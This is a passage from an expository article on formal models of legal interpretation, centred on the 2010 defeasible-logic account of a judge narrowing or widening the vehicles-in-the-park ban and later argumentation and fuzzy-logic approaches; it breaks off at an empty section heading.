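# Leon van der Torre and co-authors on a logic of legal interpretation

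## The problem of applying a fixed rule to an unforeseen case

Legal interpretation is deciding what a legal text means and whether it covers a particular case. The standard example, from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it also bans the bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes that Hart asked about in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). *A Logical Understanding of Legal Interpretation* (2010), a three-page paper by Guido Boella, Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and Leon van der Torre, uses Hart's example of the bicycle in the park and formally models a judge who narrows or widens a rule without rewriting it. Van der Torre also helped develop Eunomos, a system in which people record interpretations beside the text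 of the law.

### Core, penumbra and open texture

In Hart's explanation, people can communicate rules only if a general word like "vehicle" has some standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these the core of settled meaning, and he called the cases that share only some of their features the penumbra. A bicycle carries a person along a road, as a car does, but it has no engine, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a vehicle. Hart insisted that no one can make this decision by deduction, which yields a conclusion only after someone has classified the bicycle.

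A judge can try to avoid the choice by fixing a definition in advance. Hart gave the example of picking out three features of a car (normally used on land, able to carry a person, able to propel itself) and treating them as necessary and sufficient for "vehicle" in every context. This definition would allow bicycles and aeroplanes in the park and exclude a child's electric toy car, regardless of what anyone wanted the rule to do.

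In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how legal terms clearly cover some cases and leave others open to dispute. He also explained why drafters cannot avoid this by writing a longer rule. Legislators do not know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, so their own aim is partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park was worth excluding cars, buses and motorcycles, but they had not considered whether it was also worth the loss to children who enjoy electric toy cars. Canons of interpretation reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, since they are themselves general rules in general words.

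The American legal theorist Lon Fuller also attacked the core. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of words fixes the clear cases. He responded with the example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the makers of the ban wanted to stop a monument. A rule's purpose can therefore create doubt even when its wording is clear. This kind of doubt is important to the 2010 model because, in one of its scenarios, the judge starts from a definition under which bicycles are clearly vehicles.

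### One reading, written as a program

Open texture is a problem for judges and a bigger one for programs, because a program needs its definitions before the cases arrive. The best-known early attempt to turn a statute into code is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), in which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted form of logic. Section 1(1) of the Act gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect if, at the time of birth, the father or mother was a citizen or had settled there. The Prolog version stays close to this wording: x is a British citizen if x was born in the U.K. on date y, y is on or after commencement, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the system works backwards from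 the conclusion to the conditions, replaces each defined concept with its definition, and gets the remaining facts from the user.

The Act contains vague phrases that it never defines, such as "having reasonable excuse" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues assumed that such phrases always apply and included the assumption in the answer, so that Peter is a citizen, *if* he is of good character. This discloses the assumption but leaves the user to decide the hard question of whether it holds. A park program built the same way would report that the cyclist broke the rule, if a bicycle is a vehicle.

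Sergot and colleagues stressed that they were applying rules mechanically and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. They had chosen the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, had no case law yet. Their work still turned up a case that the drafters had apparently not foreseen. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. If the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the child is a citizen must be withdrawn, but the drafters made no provision for this.

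Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, who helped build the program, returned to its limits in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought a simple system with a single, fixed interpretation could help with the routine administration of complex law. For vague or ambiguous law, for testing draft legislation and for advising citizens, they preferred systems that hold several, possibly conflicting, interpretations. Galli and Contissa (2025), in a chapter of *A computational approach to VAT case law*, quote their concession that single-interpretation programs "can only indicate what follows from one precise interpretation of the law". Kowalski and Sergot wondered whether an expert lawyer would find that useful. Their concession repeats Hart's point about deduction from thirty-two years earlier. Galli and Contissa add that programmers usually encode the literal reading,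 so the program works for everyday cases but may fail when a case needs a less literal one.

### Separating the rule from its definitions

The 2010 model starts from the distinction between regulative norms and constitutive rules, which Boella and van der Torre had brought into their work on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting independent agents, often programs) in 2004. A regulative norm, such as the ban on vehicles in the park, makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. A constitutive rule, such as "a bike counts as a vehicle", defines a legal concept. It follows the philosopher John Searle's form "X counts as Y in context C".

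In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre restate their 2004 argument for using legal categories as well as obligations. If obligations refer directly to everyday things, the legislator must amend them whenever a new kind of thing appears. When they refer to legal categories instead, the legislator only has to change the category. For example, a new banknote can come into circulation without any change to the rules about money.

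Boella and van der Torre's running example is a fenced field. A society could forbid people to enter fenced fields, or it could treat a fenced field as somebody's property and forbid people to trespass on property. The same acts are violations either way. If the society later wants to let people into fenced fields beside the river, the first approach requires adding a permission as an exception to the ban, while the second lets it declare that a field beside the river is not property, even if fenced, and leave the ban on trespass unchanged. Using the category of property requires more rules, and Boella and van der Torre accept that a designer has to trade abstraction against complexity.

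In the 2010 model, the distinction becomes a division of powers. Only the legislator may add, change or cancel a regulative norm. The judge may revise the constitutive rules on which the norm depends, so a judge who holds that a bicycle is not a vehicle leaves the wording of the ban unchanged. This gives a fairly clear formal meaning to the idea that judges interpret the law and do not make it. It is less clear how much this restrains judges, since the riverside fields show that either kind of change can have the same practical result. The cyclist can be let in by amending either the definition or the ban.

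### Norms as partial plans

Boella and van der Torre also had an account of where norms come from. In *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (2007) they studied how agents negotiate new social norms, with a model they called the social delegation cycle. *Power in Norm Negotiation* (2007) lists its stages: the agents negotiate a social goal, then an obligation and a sanction, and then the norm is accepted. On this account, a norm is a plan for reaching a goal that the members of a society have already decided to share.

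The 2010 model therefore assigns every regulative norm a goal, meaning the social purpose that the norm serves. A function G takes a norm and returns its goal. If r2 is the ban on vehicles in the park, and the ban exists to promote road safety, then G(r2) = road safety.

Boella and colleagues asked how to model the law's interpretation mechanism in order to design more flexible computer systems regulated by norms. A designer can build a norm into a system as a hard constraint, which rules out violations, or as a soft constraint, which leaves an agent free to violate the norm at the risk of a sanction. But an agent can also spend resources obeying a norm to no purpose, leaving the system as a whole in a worse state than it could have reached. Boella and colleagues argued that in such cases the norm's scope should be narrowed or widened.

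Their model for this adjustment is replanning. An artificial agent could in principle work out beforehand what to do in every possible circumstance, but researchers in AI planning know that such universal plans are rarely practicable. It is better to make a partial plan and, when part of it becomes unfeasible, to revise that part and keep the original goal. Legislators likewise cannot list every circumstance in which a norm should or should not apply, so they enact a partial plan. The courts adapt this plan when an unforeseen case comes before them, but only within the limits set by the goal. Enacting the goal alone would not be enough, because citizens need some guidance about which of the many ways to promote road safety they should follow.

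The comparison with a planning agent is weakest in its treatment of goals. Unlike such an agent, Hart's legislators did not fully know their goal. On his account, the official who rules on the electric toy car makes the aim of the ban more definite by deciding the case. The 2010 model attaches a fixed goal to the norm, so any argument about the ban's purpose has to take place before the model can be applied.

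### Enough defeasible logic to read the rules

The logic came from Governatori, then at the Australian research organisation NICTA, and Rotolo, at the University of Bologna, who had published an extension of defeasible logic in 2008. In defeasible logic a conclusion holds unless an applicable contrary rule blocks it, whereas in classical logic adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. This makes defeasible logic suited to law, where general rules come with exceptions. The 2010 paper only sketches the framework. A companion paper by the same four authors, *Lex minus dixit quam voluit, lex magis dixit quam voluit* ("the law said less than it meant, the law said more than it meant", 2010), presents it in full.

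A defeasible rule has the arrow ⇒, and means that if the conditions hold, the conclusion typically holds too. A defeater, with the arrow ⇝, can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. When two rules conflict, the superiority relation determines which prevails, and r1 > r0 means that r1 does. With these pieces the park looks like this:

- r0: Bike(x) ⇒ Vehicle(x)
- r1: Bike(x), ForChildren(x) ⇝ ¬Vehicle(x)
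- r1 > r0
- r2: Vehicle(x), Park(y) ⇒ it is obligatory that ¬Enter(x, y)

The sign ¬ means "not". Under the constitutive rules r0 and r1, a bike counts as a vehicle unless it is a child's bike. Rule r2, the regulative norm, forbids any vehicle to enter any park.

In *Stable Normative Explanations*, Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023) give the standard test for when a conclusion is provable. Leaving aside strict rules, which have no exceptions and which the park example does not need, the test has two requirements. First, there must be an applicable defeasible rule for the conclusion, meaning one whose conditions are all already provable. Second, every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have at least one condition that is demonstrably unprovable or be weaker than some applicable rule on the conclusion's side. Defeaters can attack a conclusion or fend off attacks on it, but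 they cannot establish it.

The first case is an ordinary bike, to which rule r0 is applicable. The only opposing rule, r1, requires a child's bike, and there is no way to prove that this is one, so r1 is not applicable. The bike is therefore provably a vehicle, which makes r2 applicable, and the bike must stay out of the park.

If we add the fact that the bike is for children, rule r0 still applies, but so does r1, and no rule for "vehicle" is stronger than r1. "Vehicle" is therefore no longer provable. "Not a vehicle" is not provable either, because the only rule for it is a defeater. The ban applies only if "vehicle" is provable, so it does not apply here. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, as it did when the foundling's parents turned up.

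Boella and colleagues gloss r1 as meaning that a bicycle for children cannot be considered a vehicle. This is stronger than the formula, which only blocks the conclusion that it is a vehicle. The difference doesn't affect r2, but it would matter if some other norm granted a right to things that are provably *not* vehicles, because under the formula the child's bike would not qualify. By the test of Di Florio and colleagues, r1 would block r0 even without the line r1 > r0, since an applicable defeater wins unless something stronger opposes it. The line only makes explicit that r0 is not stronger.

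Prolog can express exceptions too. Sergot and colleagues wrote them into the general rule as an extra condition: a person acquires citizenship under section 11(1) if the usual requirements hold and section 11(2) does not prevent it. In defeasible logic the exception is a separate rule, so adding r1 leaves r0 unchanged. This is convenient for modelling a judge, who can add to the definitions without editing the existing ones. The time needed to work out everything a theory proves and refutes is polynomial in the theory's size, so it grows at a manageable rate as rules accumulate.

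Rule r1 is still an exception that somebody foresaw. No such rule covers Mary, the cyclist in the 2010 paper whom the police fine for riding in the park, so if there is to be an exception for her, the judge will have to supply it.

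## How the 2010 model narrows and widens a rule

The police fine Mary for riding her bike in a park where vehicles are banned. She sues the municipality because she thinks "vehicle" should not cover bikes here. In the model of Boella and colleagues, the judge cannot change the ban or its goal, only the constitutive rules that connect a bike to the word "vehicle".

### Checking for a violation

The ban is again rule r2, which the 2010 paper writes as Vehicle(x), Park(y) ⇒O ¬Enter(x, y), where O stands for "obligation". Constitutive rules use the arrow ⇒c, where c stands for "counts as". Boella and colleagues tell Mary's story twice, first with less pollution as the rule's goal, G(r2), and then with the safety of pedestrians.

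To decide whether someone has violated r2, the judge establishes that the person did what the norm forbids, as Mary did by entering. The judge must also use the constitutive rules to check whether the circumstances of the case count as the norm's conditions, a vehicle and a park. In an easy case they do, and the judge needs to check nothing further.

In a hard case, the literal result conflicts with the goal, and lawyers have a Latin maxim for each way this can happen. Under *lex magis dixit quam voluit* (the law said more than it meant), the circumstances match the norm's conditions, but the goal gives no reason to include them. The judge therefore reads the norm restrictively and finds no violation. Under *lex minus dixit quam voluit* (the law said less than it meant), the circumstances don't match the conditions, but the goal requires including them, so the judge reads the norm extensively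 and applies it to them.

### Narrowing the ban when its goal is less pollution

In the first version of the story the judge starts from a set of definitions called T:

- r3: 2wheels(x), Transport(x), ¬Engine(x) ⇒c Bike(x)
- r0: Bike(x) ⇒c Vehicle(x)

Mary's machine has two wheels, is for transport and has no engine, so it counts as a bike under r3 and a vehicle under r0. No rule supports the opposite conclusion. The ban therefore applies, and the fine is correct on a literal reading.

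But G(r2) is less pollution. The judge reasons that people who cannot cycle in the park will drive around it and then walk, so enforcing the ban against bikes would work against its own goal. The judge therefore adds a defeater and ranks it above r0:

- r4: Bike(x), Park(y) ⇝c ¬Vehicle(x)
- r4 > r0

Mary's machine is still provably a bike. But r4 now blocks r0, as r1 did in the case of the child's bike, so neither "vehicle" nor "not a vehicle" is provable. Rule r2 therefore does not apply, and Mary has not violated it.

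### Widening the ban when its goal is pedestrian safety

In the second version the judge starts from a different set, T′, which keeps r3, drops r0 and adds:

- r5: Bike(x) ⇝c Vehicle(x)
- r6: Transport(x), ¬Engine(x) ⇒c ¬Vehicle(x)
- r5 > r6

Under r6, a means of transport without an engine is typically not a vehicle. The defeater r5 blocks this conclusion for bikes without showing that they *are* vehicles. Both rules are applicable and r5 is stronger, so T′ leaves open whether bikes are vehicles, although Boella and colleagues introduce it as excluding them. Whether bikes are excluded or the question stays open, r2 does not apply and Mary has done nothing wrong.

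This time the judge finds that leaving bikes out of the ban would defeat its goal, and turns r5 into an ordinary defeasible rule:

- r5′: Bike(x) ⇒c Vehicle(x)

Now "vehicle" is provable, provided r5′ keeps r5's priority over r6. The 2010 paper doesn't state this condition explicitly, but without that priority r6 would block r5′. Once "vehicle" is proved, r2 applies and Mary has broken the ban.

| Provable? | T | T with r4 | T′ | T′ with r5′ |
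|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vehicle | yes | no | no | yes |
| Not a vehicle | no | no | no | no |
| Obligation not to enter | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mary violated r2 | yes | no | no | yes |

### How far each change reaches

Boella and colleagues describe both revisions as local, made for Mary's situation and for the purposes of r2. The defeater r4 is fairly close to local because its condition Park(y) limits its effect to cases whose facts include a park. But nothing in r4 relates the bike to the park, and in those cases it removes bikes from every norm about vehicles. For example, a by-law requiring vehicles in the park to carry lights at night would no longer cover bikes.

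The new rule r5′ requires only that the thing be a bike. Under it, any norm that mentions vehicles applies to bicycles, including a norm on compulsory insurance that has nothing to do with pedestrians in parks. The judge could make r5′ about as local as r4 by adding Park(y). Confining its effect to r2 is harder, because r2 would have to be reworded to mention a separate concept, such as "vehicle for the purposes of r2", and only the legislator may reword a norm.

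The four authors give an example of this in their companion paper, which Casanovas, Pagallo and colleagues (2010) included in *AI Approaches to the Complexity of Legal Systems*. Besides the ban on entering, the example contains a norm that forbids vehicles to stop in narrow spaces, with the goal of fast circulation. Once the judge counts bikes as vehicles to keep them out of the park, the no-stopping rule covers them too.

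### Reasoning about goals inside the logic

Nothing in T connects cycling with pollution. The judge predicts that a ban on bikes would lead people to drive, and the logic applies only after the judge has accepted that prediction. The prediction is not very secure, because someone who can't cycle through the park might cycle around it, or get off and push.

For such premises, the companion paper adds another kind of rule, written with the arrow ⇒G, that states which goals a situation promotes. In the pedestrian version of Mary's story, one goal rule states that riding a bike into a park promotes fast circulation. Another states that fast circulation works against pedestrian safety if the park has narrow spaces and unprotected play areas for children. Together with the facts about the park, these rules imply that Mary's ride undermines the goal of the ban. This result counts against her only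 if it follows with the facts of her case and not without them, so that she is not held responsible for a park that was dangerous anyway.

This is an improvement because an opponent can now see the judge's premise and attack it with a contrary rule. However, the premise is no better supported than before, and someone still has to write it.

The judge must also run a what-if test: would the goal have been achieved if the person had behaved in the opposite way? The companion paper combines this with three other yes-or-no questions (whether the norm applies, whether the person did what it demands, whether the goal was achieved) and sorts the sixteen possible answers. In eight of them the person did not do what the norm demands. They can be arranged like this:

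| Was the goal achieved? | Would compliance have achieved it? | If the definitions leave the case outside the norm | If the definitions bring the case under the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no violation | judge narrows, no violation |
| no | yes | judge widens, violation | violation |
| yes | no | no violation | judge narrows, no violation |
| yes | yes | no violation | judge narrows, no violation |

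The last two columns show the same verdict in every row. If these were the only tests, Mary would be a violator exactly when her ride failed the goal and staying out would have served it, whether or not the existing definitions treated a bike as a vehicle. That is hard to reconcile with the four authors' own argument that a goal alone gives citizens too little guidance. Any restraint on the judge must come from the further limits that the companion paper places on revision.

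### Two limits on the judge

A judge may not revise a rule in a way that undermines the goal of another applicable norm if that goal is at least as important as the one the judge is trying to serve. This test requires a ranking of goals, which the companion paper adds to the model. In the example with the no-stopping rule, the judge may widen the ban because pedestrian safety ranks above fast circulation. The ranking also helps when norms conflict directly. For example, one rule might forbid drivers to stop on a highway outside authorised areas, while another orders a driver responsible for a serious crash to stop. If the law does not settle which prevails, the duty to stop takes priority, because protecting life from imminent danger matters more than road safety in general.

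The other limit is conceptual. Suppose Mary walks into the park with a gun. This endangers pedestrians, so keeping her out would serve the goal of the ban, but a gun is not a vehicle. Unless some other norm forbids guns in parks, she may enter. Formally, the companion paper allows widening only where the existing rules already contain a chain of reasoning from the facts of the case to the missing condition, even if a link in the chain is just a defeater. This is why T′ includes r5, which marks bikes as a penumbral case, close enough to a vehicle that a judge may later treat them as one. To do so, the judge upgrades the defeater to a defeasible rule and ranks it above the opposing rules. The change of ranking is essential because, in this fuller version, the starting definitions prove that a bike is not a vehicle.

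The gun example is convincing, but the solution is awkward because someone must have written the defeater in advance. If the definitions mention bikes and contain nothing that leads from an electric scooter to "vehicle", the judge cannot extend the ban to scooters, even if they hit many pedestrians. A version of Mary's case in the same paper has a broader defeater that covers anything used for transport, which would let the judge extend the ban to scooters and perhaps roller skates. Whoever writes the definitions therefore determines how wide the penumbra is, although the model is meant for cases that nobody foresaw.

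To narrow a rule, the judge writes a new defeater instead of upgrading an old one. Its conditions are all the facts that the judge has listed as the context of the case. If the list is "bike" and "park", the result is r4. If the judge also lists the narrow spaces and the play area, the exception covers fewer parks and the next cyclist may not benefit from it. The definition of a context requires only that the facts be relevant to the case, so the judge exercises much of their discretion in choosing which facts to list.

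### Who decides what the ban is for

Because the verdict depends so closely on the goal, a dispute about the goal is also a dispute about the outcome. If T stays the same but the purpose of the ban changes from less pollution to pedestrian safety, Mary loses the case she had won under the what-if test. The companion paper treats goals as if the norms specified them, but acknowledges that judges usually have to establish them by argument during the trial.

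Canale and Tuzet, in *Inferring the Intention*, explain why that argument is difficult. A legislature is a collective body, and many legal writers deny that it has an intention at all. Even if it has one, the preparatory documents are often poor evidence of it, especially for old statutes. Where the executive effectively controls legislation, it is unclear whose intention matters. Interpreters must also decide how abstractly to state the intention, and Canale and Tuzet discuss the two Latin maxims and cite the work of Boella and his co-authors under this question. A ban made for "pedestrian safety" and a ban made for "a pleasant park" could cover different things.

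Canale and Tuzet also show that a judge can draw opposite conclusions from the same legislative silence. Suppose the wording covers a case and the legislature made no exception for it. The judge can argue that the rule applies because the legislature would have written an exception if it had wanted one, or that the rule doesn't apply because the legislature would have made an exception if it had thought of the case. A judge can also argue both ways when the wording leaves a case out. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a man who had offered an undercover officer an automatic weapon in exchange for cocaine had "used" a firearm in a drug crime, partly because Congress could have limited the statute to use as a weapon and did not. Canale and Tuzet point out that this conclusion is provisional, because the statute's purpose or other legal materials might support the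 narrower reading.

The 2010 model is designed for judges who ask what the legislature *would* have done. Both of Mary's judges reason this way, one to acquit her and the other to convict her. A judge who argues instead from what the legislature could have written but did not would leave T and T′ unchanged. The model provides no way to decide which of these judges is right.

### Becoming a violator afterwards

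When Mary entered the park under T′, no rule obliged her to stay out. She became a violator when the judge replaced r5 with r5′, and Boella and colleagues acknowledge that widening has this effect. In the companion paper they add that only a court can adapt a norm, and that it does so when it evaluates someone's behaviour. Mary therefore could not have learned the new definition before she set off.

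Applying a new interpretation to past acts is harmless when a judge narrows a rule, since it releases someone from a fine. When a judge widens a rule, it is a serious objection, and many legal systems forbid courts to extend criminal offences by analogy for this reason. The model treats narrowing and widening as mirror images. Its rules carry no dates, so a judge in the model cannot announce that bikes will count as vehicles from now on and still let Mary go. The problem also affects the computer systems that the four authors had in mind. An artificial agent cannot sensibly weigh the burden of obeying a norm against the risk of a sanction if the norm may turn out to have covered its action all along.

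### Choosing between revisions with the same result

Some of the four authors later developed the idea that interpreting a norm can mean revising its definitions. Roversi and Rotolo (2012), in *Constitutive Rules and Coherence in Legal Argumentation*, applied it to both extensive and restrictive interpretation and proposed criteria for evaluating the arguments. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Narrowing Legal Concepts*, and Rotolo (2012), in *Narrowing Concepts in Legal Reasoning*, focused on restrictive interpretation.

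A judge who has decided to revise a rule can still do it in several ways. The companion paper proves that both of its operations satisfy a version of the AGM postulates, the standard conditions for rational belief change published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985. This is only limited reassurance, because in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) cite earlier work in which revisions of this kind of theory satisfied every postulate and were still useless for their purpose.

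Governatori and colleagues studied an alternative that leaves every rule in place and changes only the superiority relation. They did so because people in court usually can't change the law but can argue about which norm prevails. In their example, Charlie, an immigrant whose father is Italian, applies to join the Italian army under a law of 1992. The army rejects him under an article of the constitution, on the principle that the higher source of law prevails. His lawyer replies that the more specific law prevails. The two sides agree on the facts and the rules and disagree only about which rule prevails.

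The main computational result is that revising a theory by changing only the superiority relation is in general an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. By contrast, working out what a given theory proves takes only linear time in the logic of the companion paper. Re-ranking the rules would not have helped Mary's judges anyway. In T no rule opposes r0, so there is nothing to rank. In T′ the only rule in favour of "vehicle" is a defeater, and a defeater cannot prove its conclusion however it is ranked.

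Olivieri, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Revising non-monotonic theories with sufficient and necessary conditions*, studied changing the rules themselves. If the reviser may add rules, blocking a conclusion is easy, because one new rule for the opposite conclusion is enough. The judge does essentially this with r4. If the reviser may only delete rules, deleting every rule that supports the conclusion is still easy, but it removes more rules than necessary. Finding a minimal set to delete is NP-hard.

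They illustrate this with a murder trial in which three rules support John's guilt: he owns a gun, a picture places him in the area, and a witness heard him speak hatefully of the victim. Three other rules point to his innocence. Under one ranking, only the gun rule is strong enough to defeat two of the opposing rules, so John's lawyer needs to remove just that one. Under another ranking, any two of the three rules are enough to prove guilt, so the lawyer has to remove two.

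Olivieri and colleagues want few deletions because a lawyer has to justify each one, and a short attack is more persuasive. Counting the changed rules is less helpful to Mary's judge, who could delete r0, add r4, add a defeater for all bikes everywhere, or add one that lists every detail of Mary's ride. Each option changes one rule and cancels her fine, but they have different effects on later cyclists.

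## How a system can choose between rival readings

The judge in the 2010 model can argue for an interpretation only by appealing to the rule's purpose. Mary's opponents might argue that ordinary English speakers call a bike a vehicle, or that an earlier court did, but the model cannot represent either argument. Other researchers have represented several kinds of interpretive argument together and given the system a way to settle conflicts between them.

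### Weighing reasons and separating contexts

Boella and colleagues compared their model with two earlier accounts. One is Reason-Based Logic, which the Dutch legal theorist Jaap Hage presented in *Reasoning with Rules* (1997). According to *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Formal Argumentation for Legal Interpretation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017), the fact that a case meets a rule's conditions is usually a reason to apply the rule, but other reasons can compete with it, including the legislator's purposes in making the rule.

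In the pollution version of Mary's story, her riding a vehicle into a park is a reason to apply the ban, and the extra car traffic is a reason not to. If the second reason outweighs the first, the ban does not apply to her, but her bike is still a vehicle. A by-law on vehicle lights would therefore still cover it, which is an advantage over the defeater r4. The disadvantage is that the judge now sets aside the ban itself, so the 2010 model's division between the legislator's rules and the judge's definitions disappears.

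The other account is Davide Grossi's 2007 work on counts-as rules that hold only in a given context. A bike can count as a vehicle under traffic law but not under park regulations, without contradiction. This would stop the new rule r5′ from applying to compulsory insurance. But Grossi's account gives the judge no way to choose which definition to adopt within a context, and the parties in court disagree about that choice.

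### Canons as patterns of argument

Lawyers use standard interpretive arguments, known as canons. The Italian jurist Giovanni Tarello listed fourteen in 1980, including the argument that a reading is wrong if it makes the provision redundant. Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers listed eleven in 1991, including arguments from ordinary meaning, technical meaning, precedent, history and purpose.

Early programs did not need this stock because they had a single, fixed interpretation. Janeček and Sartor explain in *Legal interpretation and AI* (2026) that an argumentation system can use the stock because it accepts conflicting premises, builds arguments from them and works out which arguments survive.

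Sartor, Walton, Macagno and Rotolo applied this approach to the canons in 2014, using ASPIC+, a general framework for arguments built from strict and defeasible rules. The conclusion of each argument was an obligation to adopt a certain reading. *An Argumentation Framework for Contested Cases of Statutory Interpretation* (Walton, Sartor and Macagno, 2016) replaced the obligation with a claim about which interpretation is best. They write BestInt(E, D) for the best interpretation of expression E in document D.

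Their main example is *Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council*, in which an employee sought compensation for the humiliation and distress of an unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 1996 allows compensation for "loss", and the employer said that this meant financial loss only. The employer's argument from ordinary language looks like this:

1. The word "loss" occurs in section 123(1) of the Act.
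2. Reading "loss" there as *pecuniary loss* fits ordinary language.
3. If E occurs in D, and reading E in D as M fits ordinary language ⇒ BestInt(E, D) ≡ M.
4. Therefore BestInt("loss", section 123(1)) ≡ *pecuniary loss*.

Line 3 is the canon, written as a defeasible rule. Line 2 needs its own argument, such as evidence that people commonly understand the word this way. Walton and colleagues add a strict rule to connect the meaning of the word to a person's compensation. If the best interpretation of "loss" is *pecuniary loss*, then a person has a loss under the Act if and only if they have a pecuniary loss. On this reading, if John lost 100 euros through his dismissal, he has a loss of 100 euros under the Act.

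An opponent can undermine line 2 of this argument with evidence that people use "loss" more widely, or rebut line 4 with an argument from technical language that "loss" means *pecuniary or emotional loss*. The opponent can also undercut the step between these lines by arguing that section 123(1) is a technical context, where the ordinary-language canon does not apply. Undercutting does not support a different reading, so the employer could still reach the same conclusion by another canon.

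If the ordinary and technical readings rebut each other and neither is stronger, Walton and colleagues look at the preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of compatible arguments that contain a counterargument to every attack on their members. One set contains the ordinary reading and another contains the technical one, so both readings are defensible and neither is justified. John still gets his 100 euros, because a financial loss is a loss on either reading. The court has to choose only if he also claims for distress. In the defeasible logic of the 2010 model, two opposing rules of equal rank would block each other, and John's claim would fail.

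Janeček and Sartor connect this approach with the 2010 model. In their version of the park, a guardian stops Tom, a boy on a small bicycle, and argues from ordinary language that "vehicle" includes bicycles. Tom's side argues from purpose that it excludes children's bicycles, since allowing them lets families enjoy the park with little burden on anyone else. Whichever argument wins supports a constitutive rule, such as "if Tom's device is a bicycle, it is a vehicle". The definitions that the judge revised directly in the 2010 model are now conclusions of arguments, so an opponent can attack the reasons for them.

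### Ranking the canons

Tom wins in this example because Janeček and Sartor assume that the purpose argument is stronger. Such a ranking can be the conclusion of a further argument. Italy's Court of Cassation used to read "loss" in article 2043 of the civil code as financial loss, in line with legal history, but later extended it to damage to health. As Walton and colleagues reconstruct the case, the argument from substantive reasons prevailed over the argument from history because it served a constitutional value.

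A court can also resolve a conflict without ranking any canons. In *Dunnachie* both sides had a precedent. *Norton Tool Co. v Tewson* confined "loss" to financial loss, while Lord Hoffmann had remarked in *Johnson v Unisys* that it could extend to emotional loss. MacCormick argued that the remark was not a binding precedent, since the decision in *Johnson* had not depended on it and other courts had not followed it. This removes a premise from the argument for including emotional loss, and the argument for confining "loss" to financial loss survives.

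Where a ranking is necessary, the system also needs a way to work out the strength of a whole argument from the strength of its rules. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) uses an example about a party to show that the method chosen can change the outcome. Your mother says that if you drink, you must not drive (priority 3, the highest). Your best friend says that if you go, you must drive (priority 2), and an acquaintance says that if you go, you must drink (priority 1). The argument against driving uses the acquaintance's rule and then your mother's. If an argument is as strong as its last rule, this one beats your friend's and you don't drive. If an argument is as strong as its weakest rule, the acquaintance's rule makes this one weaker than your friend's, so you drive.

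Walton and colleagues compare arguments by their last defeasible rule. In the argument about "loss", that rule is the canon itself, so they compare ordinary language with technical language as such. The strength of the evidence that a reading fits ordinary language makes no difference, provided the premise survives attack, though a judge would probably give that evidence weight.

Legal traditions offer only partial rankings. Robert Alexy and Ralf Dreier reported, for example, that ordinary meaning takes priority over technical meaning in German criminal law. Readers' reactions might help rank the rest. *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports a survey in which 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people interpreted the disputed words in 180 cases where a judge had relied on one canon at the expense of another. About three-quarters of the participants tended to agree on the reading that one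 of the two canons supported. Their agreement is evidence about the plain meaning in each dispute, so it would not settle a case like Tom's, where the argument from purpose is a reason to depart from plain meaning.

### Membership by degrees

In all these arguments, a concept either covers a case or doesn't. In *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Formal Argumentation*, van der Torre and five co-authors let a concept cover a case to a degree. They use fuzzy logic, in which an object's membership in a set can be any number from 0 to 1. Degrees are combined with one operation for "and", written T, and another for "or", written S. T is commonly the minimum and S the maximum, so "tall and rich" is only as true as the less true of "tall" and "rich".

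To get the degrees, da Costa Pereira and colleagues borrow the psychological theory that people classify things by comparing them with typical examples, or prototypes. If *c* is the number of features that objects *a* and *b* share, and *dis* is the number that only one of them has, their similarity is

s(a, b) = c / (c + dis).

An object belongs to a category to the degree that it is similar to the category's prototype. If there are several prototypes, S combines the similarities, and if S is the maximum, only the closest prototype counts. The prototypes may vary with the goal of the norm, because a legislator concerned about pollution may picture different vehicles from one concerned about pedestrians. T combines the degrees to which a rule's separate conditions hold into a single degree for all of them together.

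Sterility shows how far the goal can change a degree. The Italian Legislative Act 40/2004 allowed medically assisted reproduction only in cases of sterility or infertility. If its goal was to prevent eugenic selection, da Costa Pereira and colleagues suggest a strict definition:

μ(x) = 1 − k/n(x),

where n(x) is the number of ovulations after which couple x conceives and k is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. With k = 1, a couple that conceives at the first ovulation is sterile to degree 0, and one that conceives at the second to degree 0.5. (The paper gives 0.75 for the third, but the formula gives about 0.67.) If the goal was instead to help couples pass on their genes, a couple with a severe hereditary disease could be sterile to a degree close to 1, however easily they conceive.

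The degrees then enter an argumentation system. An argument's strength depends on the degrees of its premises and rules. Undercutting always succeeds, while a rebutting or undermining argument defeats its target only if it is not weaker than the part it attacks. Finally, each argument A receives an acceptance value α(A):

α(A) = min{strength of A, 1 − the highest α among the arguments that defeat A}.

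An argument's acceptability cannot exceed its strength, and the more acceptable its best opponent is, the less acceptable the argument can be. Because the acceptability values depend on one another, a computer starts with every argument at full strength and repeatedly moves each value halfway towards the one the formula gives, until the values settle.

### The case of the fertile couple

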